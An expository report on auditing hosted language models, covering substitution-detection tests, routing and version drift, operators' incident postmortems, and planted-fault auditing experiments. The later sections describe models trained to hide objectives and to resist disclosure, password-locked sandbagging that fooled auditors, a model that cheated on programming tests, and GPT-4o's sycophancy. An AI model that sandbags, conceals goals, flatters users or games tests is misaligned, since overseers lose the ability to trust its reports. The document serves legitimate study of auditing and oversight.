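An auditor can also run a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, and compare the score with the published one. Rounding a model's weights barely changes these scores. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Benchmark questions are also public, so a host could easily recognise them. If the host doesn't disclose its temperature setting, that setting could also explain a poor score, even if the model is the one advertised.

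A third idea is to turn off random sampling and check whether the hosted model's answers are identical to those the auditor generates with the same model. However, differences in hardware and inference code can change the text. Cai and colleagues tried 100 prompts on two small models, and no hosted answer exactly matched the one they generated themselves. An auditor who treated every mismatch as fraud would therefore accuse honest providers too.

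The best of the software checks uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. These carry much more information than the chosen words, and Cai and colleagues think they can expose even rounding or a minor change of version. But they also vary somewhat between chips and versions of the inference code, particularly in the first few tokens. Access is a larger problem, because a host can avoid the check by not supplying log probabilities. Of eleven services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four returned none and seven returned between one and twenty per position.

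### Making allowance for honest hosts

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, and a host that suspects an audit might notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes sending the host each prompt only once. The auditor also collects many answers to the prompt, say 100, from a private copy of the published weights. The auditor scores every answer by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens its tokens were, then ranks the host's answer among the others. An honest host's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly. If the host serves a damaged copy that tends to pick less likely tokens, the ranks bunch towards one end, and a standard statistical test can detect this.

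The paper reports that this method outperformed the kernel test in every setting examined, with the same number of requests to the host. The settings included a rounded copy, a copy with further training and a different model. On five models hosted by commercial providers, the method's results mostly matched those of the older tests.

Both methods compare the host with a single reference copy. *API-TAIL*, published by TokenRhythm Technologies in October 2026, instead allows for any legitimate way of running the model. It relies on how improbable each answer is under the advertised model.

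The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a predictable word scores near zero and an unlikely one scores high. Let $s_t$ be the surprisal of the token at position $t$. Let $H_t$ be the surprisal that the advertised model would produce there on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. The whole answer then gets the score

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

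which is near zero for typical text from the advertised model. A change of temperature or a penalty on repeated words shifts the scores of all the answers together. A host that sends one request in ten to another model leaves most answers alone and adds a few very odd ones. The auditor therefore adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores balance around zero, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. Before the audit, the auditor runs the same procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations to see how many such answers an honest host might produce. With 200 requests, the limit came out at between five and eight.

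TokenRhythm tried this on 26 endpoints that it judged honest, all reached through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. Each endpoint served either Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, or Google's Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. However, TokenRhythm had judged honesty from public documentation and a brief test of whether the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. It could not inspect their weights, so it would have counted an endpoint with a well-hidden substitution as honest.

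The allowance for ordinary engineering choices was important. When the researchers removed repetition penalties from their list of legitimate configurations, the test falsely flagged Alibaba's endpoint for its own model in 26.9% of short-answer audits.

To measure detection, the researchers mixed actual answers from a substitute model into genuine answers that they had generated themselves. The table gives the detection rate when the substitute supplied 10% of the answers in an audit of 200 requests.

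| Advertised model | Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper relative | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an independent host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
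| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from the developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The detection rate is at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 cases, which is impressive for an audit costing less than 16 cents in fees. The exceptions all involve the previous release of the advertised model, a substitution a host could easily make by failing to update its servers. On longer answers, the test detected this release 69% of the time when the answers came from an independent host and never when they came from the developer, although the substitute had the same name in both cases. Evidently the serving stack can affect the text enough to determine whether an audit succeeds.

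The audits also rarely caught coarse rounding. On short answers, endpoints that openly served 4-bit copies failed at most 1.3% of their audits. A customer might well care less about an added system prompt than about rounding, but one host that documents adding its own prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, presumably because that prompt lay outside the range the auditor had allowed for.

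TokenRhythm found that, with the same allowance for honest variation, the rank test and the kernel test both missed 10% substitution every time in its main short-answer comparisons. The tests in the earlier papers had to tolerate fewer harmless departures and could use a lower alarm threshold, so the results don't contradict each other. A company ran this comparison between its own method and adapted versions of other people's, so an independent repetition would be worthwhile.

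### Why the tests need the weights

All of these tests need data that the host does not supply, but anyone who has the weights can compute it. The kernel test needs sample answers from the genuine model, the rank test needs sample answers and a ranking of possible tokens, and API-TAIL needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Restricting API-TAIL to the top 20 tokens, about as many as the less restrictive hosts reveal, reduced its detection rate on long Qwen answers from 69% to 8%, because most of the evidence came from tokens to which the advertised model gave very low probabilities.

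An open-weight model is the easiest kind to check, even when somebody else hosts it. API-TAIL took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor to score 200 answers, so an insurer could rent a machine once a month to check its host and leave the daily serving to the host. The insurer would gain no operator control, but it would be better able to notice a change. For this reason, an organisation that decides it can't afford to run its own model might prefer a hosted open-weight model to a closed one.

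*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the host of a closed model briefly gives a trusted auditor access to the weights. During this setup, the auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes the model's reasoning summaries favour a secret set of words. The auditor can later check a summary for those words without seeing the weights again. The scheme requires the host's cooperation and covers only the summary, so a host could produce the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one.

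Without such help, an outsider who tests a closed model can only compare the service with itself, on different dates or through different routes.

### One Gemini name, two routes

In June 2026 an independent researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's own interface and through OpenRouter at the same time. Language models from eleven companies then graded the answers. By their median scores, the system behind OpenRouter complied with 57% of the requests and the system behind Google's interface complied with 12%. All eleven graders scored compliance higher for OpenRouter.

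The two routes gave similar results on the most dangerous requests. By a cruder automatic measure, the OpenRouter route complied with two of these 14 requests and Google's with one. Of the other 85 requests, the OpenRouter route complied with 55 and Google's with five. An evaluator who tested only for catastrophic help would therefore have judged the two systems equivalent.

The researcher also checked whether the method itself might create such a gap. Sending the requests twice through OpenRouter gave compliance rates of about 19% both times, so the procedure doesn't seem to produce differences by itself. (Those rates are lower than 57% because the service had changed by the time of this control.) OpenRouter also lets customers choose between two Google services that supply the model. Both returned the same dated version string, but the automatic measure showed 27% compliance through one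 and 2% through the other. That measure can miss compliance when an answer lacks the expected label, but a reading of similar unlabelled answers found that 94% were plain refusals.

Behaviour also changed over time under the same version string. Five measurements of the OpenRouter route under one dated string, spread over twelve days, gave compliance rates of 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%. Sampling error on the first figure gives a range of 47% to 66%, so chance in a single run is unlikely to explain the last one. This is a more serious problem for auditors than the changes in ChatGPT, because a dated version is supposed to stay the same. A safety result from the first day would have understated how cautious the system was by the twelfth, and drift in the other direction would have made the system look more cautious than it was.

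The researcher offers these results as proof that such a gap can occur and does not estimate how common it is. The test covered one model name, one marketplace and 100 requests. The main comparison took one answer per request, and 36 of the 100 decisions changed between two runs of the OpenRouter route even though the total stayed at 57. The measurements over time are also single runs, so they show a decline but not whether it was gradual or sudden. OpenRouter supplied the labels for the two Google services, so the difference between them could come from what OpenRouter forwards rather than from Google. Google's own interface did not recognise the dated version.

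### What providers publish

A provider could spare outsiders some of this work by stating which system it evaluated and which one it is serving. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reviewed seven developers and six hosting companies and found that none does this fully. The full standard requires a provider to give the exact version of the model it evaluated, identify the version it is serving in the interface, and say which changes lead it to retest or to narrow its earlier claims.

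The review covers only public documents. Some companies may well keep complete records internally, and a large customer might obtain them under contract. Anyone else reading a published safety score has to assume that the version tested is close enough to the version in service.

The same paper describes four small probes of live systems. Results differed between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, between languages within a single deployment, and over 30 days of repeated testing. Systems also differed in how they steer a conversation towards safety without refusing. Since no provider had publicly tied its service to a particular evaluated version, the paper does not attribute any of these differences to a cause.

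### Finding the cause of a difference

Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way to separate a closed model's behaviour from that of the software around it. They call this the credit assignment problem. Even if the host kept the version exactly the same, researchers could only evaluate the product as a whole and compare it with other products. They could not explain why it behaved as it did.

The Gemini test shows that an outsider can rule out some explanations for a gap in compliance, but not all. Sending identical requests at the same moment ruled out wording and timing. Switching off the content filters that Google lets customers adjust left compliance almost unchanged, at three in 100 compared with four in 80, so those filters were not responsible. Repeating 20 of the requests five times made rounding noise an unlikely explanation, because the gap always ran in the same direction.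 The remaining explanations included different weights, a hidden instruction and some other difference in configuration, and an outsider could not distinguish between them by sending more requests.

Asking the model for its reasons did not help. On one of the two routes, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered rule that was not in the researcher's instructions, while on the other route none did. The host may have added the rule without showing it to the researcher, or the model may have made it up, and an outside researcher cannot tell which.

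If a hosted model has open weights, the customer can also test those weights without the host. For example, if an insurer's hosted assistant starts rejecting claims for gradual leaks, the insurer can run the published weights on the same claims with only its own system prompt. If the model still rejects them, the published weights and the insurer's prompt are enough to explain the behaviour. If it approves them, the host has changed something. The change could be in the rounding, the sampling, a filter, an added instruction or the weights themselves, and only the host can check which.

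## What operators found in their own serving systems

When customers complain that a model's answers have got worse, operators sometimes investigate and publish what they find. Most of these incident reports come from companies with full operator control, so they give some idea of how quickly an organisation with that control can find a fault and how well it can explain it.

### Three faults at once in Claude's servers

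In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the serving stack.

One fault was in Anthropic's router, which from 5 August sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers being prepared for a version that could read a million tokens at once. Those requests got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the model. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across machines, sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before, so some users were affected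 much more than others. About 30% of those who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share peaked at 0.18% of requests for customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon, and was less than 0.0004% for those who used Google's cloud. Anthropic corrected the router on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and took another two weeks to deploy the correction on every platform.

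On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. It doesn't report what share of requests the fault affected.

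The remaining fault took longer to understand. Before Claude's serving code picks a token, it discards the least likely candidates. Ranking them exactly is slow because a large model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a fast approximation. But a bug in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, made the approximation return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Sometimes it dropped the most probable token. Engineers had noticed the most probable token going missing in December 2024 and installed a workaround. In August 2025 they traced that problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, corrected it, and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug. They reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, nine to eighteen days after it went out. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet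 4 but reversed the change there too. Again, there is no figure for the share of requests affected.

These periods run from the start of each fault to its correction, so they are upper limits on how long detection took. They are still long for a company with full technical access to its own system. Anthropic says that its evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't connect them with that day's load balancing change.

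Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to customers' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not see many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce. An insurer that hosts its own model can examine such cases more easily because it already handles the claim files, though it will still have privacy duties to claimants. The compiler bug was difficult even for engineers with access, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

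Anthropic announced on 12 September, in a public status page entry titled *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. Customers had to wait until 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began, for the technical account.

### Faults in settings, prompts and weights

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Code describes three changes in the product built around the model: a lower default for reasoning effort, which lasted 34 days; a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, which lasted 15 days; and an instruction to be brief, which lasted four days. Anthropic says the API and the inference layer were unaffected.

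Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting and explained the change to users in the product. In internal tests, the lower setting had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users could undo the change at once, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

The reasoning bug came from a change meant to save money and time. When a user resumed a session after more than an hour away, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, because the cached copy would have expired anyway. Instead, it cleared old reasoning on every later turn. Human and automated code review, several kinds of testing and the staff's own daily use all missed the bug. Two unrelated internal changes helped hide it. One of them, a change to how the tool displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took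 over a week. Anthropic later tested its automatic reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of tests. Engineers discovered its effect only when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

A customer that had written its own software and called Claude through the API would have avoided all three problems without holding any weights. This form of operator control requires few resources, and it covered the software that failed.

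A customer's software can do little more than counteract a fault in the weights. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published four days later, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May.

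OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that after a model's initial training, the company has it write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and trains it to produce more of the answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It presents this as an early assessment, so even the company that trained the model was not certain of the cause.

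OpenAI's tests before launch covered mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. It had no launch test for flattery. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. But people tend to rate flattery well, and the trial relied on much the same kind of rating as the training, so it was a poor way to expose this flaw. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and launched the update.

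OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to see that this was a mistake. On Sunday night it used the model's steerability to reduce the flattery by editing the system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours and was possible only because the company still had the old weights.

### An investigation without a single culprit

OpenAI had less success with complaints about its programming tool Codex in autumn 2025. It put a team on the problem full time for a week, moved all its staff to the setup that customers used, and improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports no single large cause.

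The team did find smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. A bug in the sampling code could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The engineers also compared the raw tokens sent to the model across several months of software versions, which no customer could have done, and found two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools. They concluded that these did no harm.

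Part of the decline may have come from changes in how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, the model summarises it and starts again from the summary, and results get worse each time this happens. More and more sessions were reaching this point. A customer whose conversations had grown longer would have seen worse answers even though the weights were the same, and would have been wrong to suspect a switch to a cheaper model.

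### Open-weight models under load

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI publishes the weights of its GLM-5 model and also serves the model itself. In spring 2026 it described a fault that its engineers could not at first reproduce in a standard test environment. According to a news summary, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users of programming agents had reported garbled text, repetition and strange characters. Engineers reproduced the fault only after weeks of work, when they imitated the live system and raised the load. It then appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests.

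The main cause was a bug in how the system handled cached context, the stored results that save the model from rereading a text for every new token. Zhipu uses one group of machines to read requests and another to write answers. When a request ended early, the second group could give that request's memory to a new one while the first was still filling it, so data from one request could corrupt another. A second bug let the model use cached data before the data had finished loading.

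Zhipu then found a way to catch such failures as they happen. Its servers already used speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. The main model accepted unusually few guesses when an answer was garbled and unusually many when it was repetitive. The servers now stop an answer when these acceptance figures move outside set limits. Customers who see only text lack the data for this check, but an organisation that hosts a model with speculative decoding could build it.

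Faults like this also complicate replay. Suppose the insurer's assistant rejected the water-damage claim because another request had overwritten part of its cached context. If the insurer reruns the claim in June on a lightly loaded machine, the model may well approve it, and the activations that the insurer recomputes from the transcript will be those of a system working correctly. But without the fault, the model would probably assign very low probabilities to some of the recorded tokens, which would suggest that something other than the weights and the prompt had affected the answer.

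Smaller operators have problems too. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) is the company DaoCloud's account of serving GLM-5.2 on 24 Nvidia processors with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. At first the system took nearly 40 milliseconds per token on inputs of 16,000 tokens, twice the company's limit, and the team had to find out why. The problem affected speed, not answer quality. But DaoCloud's design, like Zhipu's, separates reading the input from writing the output, and an operator that adopts it must coordinate the two.

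A company that buys a hosted open-weight model can't do any of this work. When users of the search company Kagi complained that answers from GLM-4.6 stopped too early, Kagi replied that it was "probably a provider-side issue" and that a newer model should help.

### Who could have seen or avoided each fault

| Fault | Where it lay | Start to correction | What a customer could see | Would self-hosting have avoided it? |
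|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Router | 30 days | Worse answers | Yes, with one kind of server |
| Odd characters from Claude | Server configuration | 8 days | The fault itself | Yes, on other chips |
| Claude's likeliest token dropped | Compiler and sampling code | 9 to 18 days | Worse answers | Yes, on other chips |
| GPT-4o flattery | Weights | About 5 days | The fault itself | Yes, by keeping the old version |
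| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Setting | 34 days | The setting | Yes, as would calling Claude directly |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | Handling of context | 15 days | Forgetfulness | Yes, as would calling Claude directly |
| Brevity instruction in Claude Code | System prompt | 4 days | Slightly worse code | Yes, as would calling Claude directly |
| Codex switching languages | Sampling code | Not published | The fault itself | Yes, with other serving code |
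| Garbled text from GLM-5 | Cached context | Weeks | The fault itself | Probably, at low load |

Only one of these nine faults was in the weights. An auditor who studied an exact copy of Claude's weights on a separate machine in August 2025 would have found none of the three faults customers were complaining about. To find them, the auditor would have needed access to the live servers and a record of recent changes.

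The last column makes self-hosting look better than it is, because it shows only whether an organisation would have avoided someone else's faults, not the faults it would have had of its own. A self-hosting insurer would have avoided the GPT-4o update by keeping its old version, but it could also have read the same favourable test results and installed the update. The advantage of self-hosting is that nothing changes until the organisation's own staff change it, so there are fewer possible causes to check when answers get worse.

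An insurer that runs its own model may find such a fault harder to detect than a large host would. User complaints prompted the investigations of Claude, Claude Code, Codex and GLM-5, and OpenAI used feedback to judge the GPT-4o update. These companies have millions of users, some of whom post examples online. At an insurer with 200,000 claims a year, a fault as frequent as Zhipu's would spoil 60 to 100 decisions. That is one or two a week, spread among staff who might each see one and dismiss it. The insurer would need automatic checks because it couldn't rely on user reports as a large host can. Some checks are easy to build. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it releases a change, and anyone can run such a test on plain text.

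### Faults that nobody reports

Incident reports cover only faults that someone noticed and that the operator traced and chose to publish. Nobody outside the company knows how many faults are left out. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did in its report, which mentions the vanishing token of December 2024 only because a later fault led back to it. Many incidents get a line or two on a status page. In one entry, OpenAI attributes slow service in Codex to "a configuration error" without explaining the mechanism or giving the share of requests affected.

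A thorough investigation can also miss faults. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch claims to have found one in the Codex program on users' machines, dating from a release of 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Programs that Codex started could receive different environment settings from those in the user's shell. Fitch says they then fell back to other behaviour with no obvious error message, and only in released versions on certain setups, so developers working on test versions would not have seen it. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026, over three months after the release. An outsider could find it because OpenAI publishes that program's code, but only an employee could have found the cause of a similar fault in OpenAI's servers, whose code is not public.

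The companies also choose how to describe their motives. Anthropic says it cleared old reasoning from idle sessions to reduce waiting times. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who suspected the real aim was to cut costs. Outsiders can't verify the motive or Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand. OpenAI disclosed testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update only in its second account. That account is probably more reliable on this point because it is less flattering to the company.

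Nearly all the published faults were ones that annoy people, such as foreign characters, forgetfulness, bad code and cloying praise. If an insurer's assistant began to reject 2% more claims for gradual leaks, hardly anyone would recognise the fault, because each householder sees only one decision and has nothing to compare it with.

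## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults a deployed model has, so the share that an audit finds can't be measured. Researchers instead plant a known fault in a model and measure how often auditors find it. By varying what the auditors can use, they can also measure whether access to the weights helps, which matters to an organisation deciding how much operator control it needs. Steerability is relevant here only when auditors alter a model's activations to expose a fault.

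### A hidden objective

Many of these experiments follow the design of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of pleasing reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and trained it not to reveal that objective. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

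Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). One method used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that simply asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

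Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. Auditors also vary in skill, and a team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built an automated investigator, a language model with tools for chat, interpretability and searching the training data. Each copy starts without the answer, so researchers can rerun the game. A single investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. In one published run, the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a further check confirmed it.

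Anthropic found that both interpretability and searching the training data were key to winning. An organisation that downloads a model often gets what it needs for interpretability but not the training data. These results come from a single target model, and Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. A separate agent that only held conversations, hundreds at a time, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in other test models. People then had to read many suspicious-looking transcripts to pick out the real problems.

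### AuditBench

AuditBench covers 56 models, which makes it a better general test of auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, leaning towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained each behaviour into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two using sample conversations and two using documents describing the behaviour. In each pair, one version was trained more strongly than the other not to disclose its behaviour. They report that the document-trained models disclosed their behaviour on about half of the test prompts without any training against disclosure, and on about 2% after the stronger training.

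The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025. It can always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeds if any of the ten is right. This standard is generous, because an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have to check all ten. Each set-up had 16 runs on each model, for a total of 11,648.

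Three of the tools change how the investigator gets text out of the target. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the reply and the target continues from there. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue a passage with no chat format. Each of the three also has an automated version, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Another tool, Petri, is an existing program that holds probing conversations with a model and scores them.

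The five white-box tools work on activations. A sparse autoencoder lists active features. The logit lens shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The remaining two tools add a fixed set of numbers to the target model's activations, one to make its answers more honest and the other to make it more likely to disclose its behaviour.

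| Tool added to chat | Access it needs | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat and system prompt | 35.5% |
| Petri | Chat and system prompt | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Start of the reply, or chat format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | Start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | Chat format | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | Chat format | 58.0% |
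| Honesty steering | Activations | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with weaker training against disclosure. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On conversation-trained models with the same weaker training, it stayed at about 34%. Where the training against disclosure was stronger, white-box tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

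The black-box tools had limits too. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with strong training against disclosure, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Automated text completion succeeded mostly on document-trained models, where it reached 86.6% and 82.6%. Those models had learned their behaviour from plain documents, which probably explains why asking them to continue plain text brought it out. A flaw not learned from such documents might be much harder to find this way.

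The best tool also depended on the behaviour. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in one run out of 16 with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either automated prefilling or text completion. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Automated user sampling did, because the target wrote user messages in which the user said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the target treated staff from different companies.

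### From evidence to a correct diagnosis

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence but doesn't help the investigator. Evidence of a flaw is much easier to recognise when the flaw is already known. When one target model could not solve a programming task, it cheated by writing a program that gave the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which were a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

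Investigators also never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The automated version of the tool reliably brought out some behaviours in document-trained models, but investigators with the plain tool succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Both versions had the same access to the target, but the automated one did not rely on the investigator to think of good prompts or keep trying.

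Other tools distracted investigators from work they would otherwise have done. Investigators that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many probes as those with chat alone. They detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they detected a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone. Honesty steering often made targets report faults they didn't have, so investigators followed false leads.

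A more capable investigator might use the same tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that automating a tool may matter less as agents improve. The tools also differed in ways unrelated to access. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle each returned an analysis of the same 50 general prompts, while the automated black-box tools accepted hints and could be run again. AuditBench therefore shows that these particular white-box tools did worse than these particular black-box tools, not that activations contain less useful evidence than text. An auditor with the weights can also always run the black-box tools.

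### Access to the chat format

Sheshadri and colleagues class prefilling, user sampling and text completion as black-box tools because these tools work only with the model's text, but many customers of hosted models couldn't use them. A chat model receives a conversation as one long string, with markers that show where each turn begins and whose it is. The serving stack normally adds these markers. To prefill a reply, an auditor must put words after the marker that opens the model's turn. User sampling requires a string that ends with the marker for the user's turn, and text completion requires a string without markers.

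None of this is possible with a service that accepts only complete chat messages. Sheshadri and colleagues' basic chat tools, which they liken to what most services offer, scored 35.5%. An insurer with that kind of access should therefore not expect to match the 58.0% scored by the best "black-box" tool.

The auditor still doesn't need to see the weights. A host could give auditors an endpoint that accepts raw text, and a vendor could include one in a sealed package that runs on the customer's machines. An organisation that self-hosts an open-weight model already has this access. AuditBench therefore gives more support for controlling the serving stack than for reading activations.

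This argument is weaker than the gap between 35.5% and 58.0% suggests, because only the automated versions of these tools beat ordinary chat. None of the 13 set-ups used a second model to write and run ordinary chat prompts in the same way. Petri comes closest, but its standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. A customer with ordinary chat access and a good generator of varied questions might well do better than 35.5%.

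Another method labelled black-box also needs unusual access. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML in 2026, compares a fine-tuned model with a reference model. Its white-box method takes the difference between the two models' weights and keeps only the strongest direction of change. Its black-box method compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens and favours the tokens whose scores differ most. The black-box method matched the white-box one on AuditBench. The white-box method did much better there than earlier methods on document-trained models, but almost no better on conversation-trained ones.

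The black-box method can also work without the original model, using a copy with a safety prompt as the reference. But the method looks for tokens that the target would almost never choose, and a host that reveals scores for only the top few tokens could leave those out.

### Models that underperform in tests

A model sandbags when it does worse in a test than it could, which could lead an auditor to underestimate a dangerous capability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models and another tried to tell which were sandbagging. Two of the models sandbagged by imitating a much weaker one in some or all of the tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant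 to look suspicious.

The auditors had the weights of all five models from the start. In the first phase, they could read activations but could not train the models or compute gradients. After 160 hours of work, they classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. They suspected all three models that were not sandbagging and said they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

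The auditors had relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They also had probes that looked for signs of deception in the models' activations. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger and would have led to somewhat better verdicts overall, but the auditors had no good way of knowing this. The probes also reacted to the double negatives, and the auditors found their scores too hard to interpret to rely on.

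In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct example of a task raised its scores sharply, which exposed it as a sandbagger. The auditors also cleared one of the sound models, but they lowered their suspicion of the other sandbagger, Oak, and ended with two correct verdicts out of five. Oak underperformed only on a set of computer security tasks, and the auditors ran out of time before training it on an example of one. Later tests suggested that such training would have exposed Oak.

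Training on a single relevant example restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but training sometimes improved models without the planted fault too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an organisation that mainly wants to know what a model can do, because it can train the model on examples of the task and measure the result without first deciding whether the original score was deliberately low.

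The contest had one team of auditors and only five models in its main round, so the verdicts don't give a reliable success rate. The opposing team had also designed its models to mislead. Even so, holding the weights was clearly not enough, and training the models was more useful than looking inside them. Some hosts sell training as a service, so an auditor may be able to get part of this benefit without the weights.

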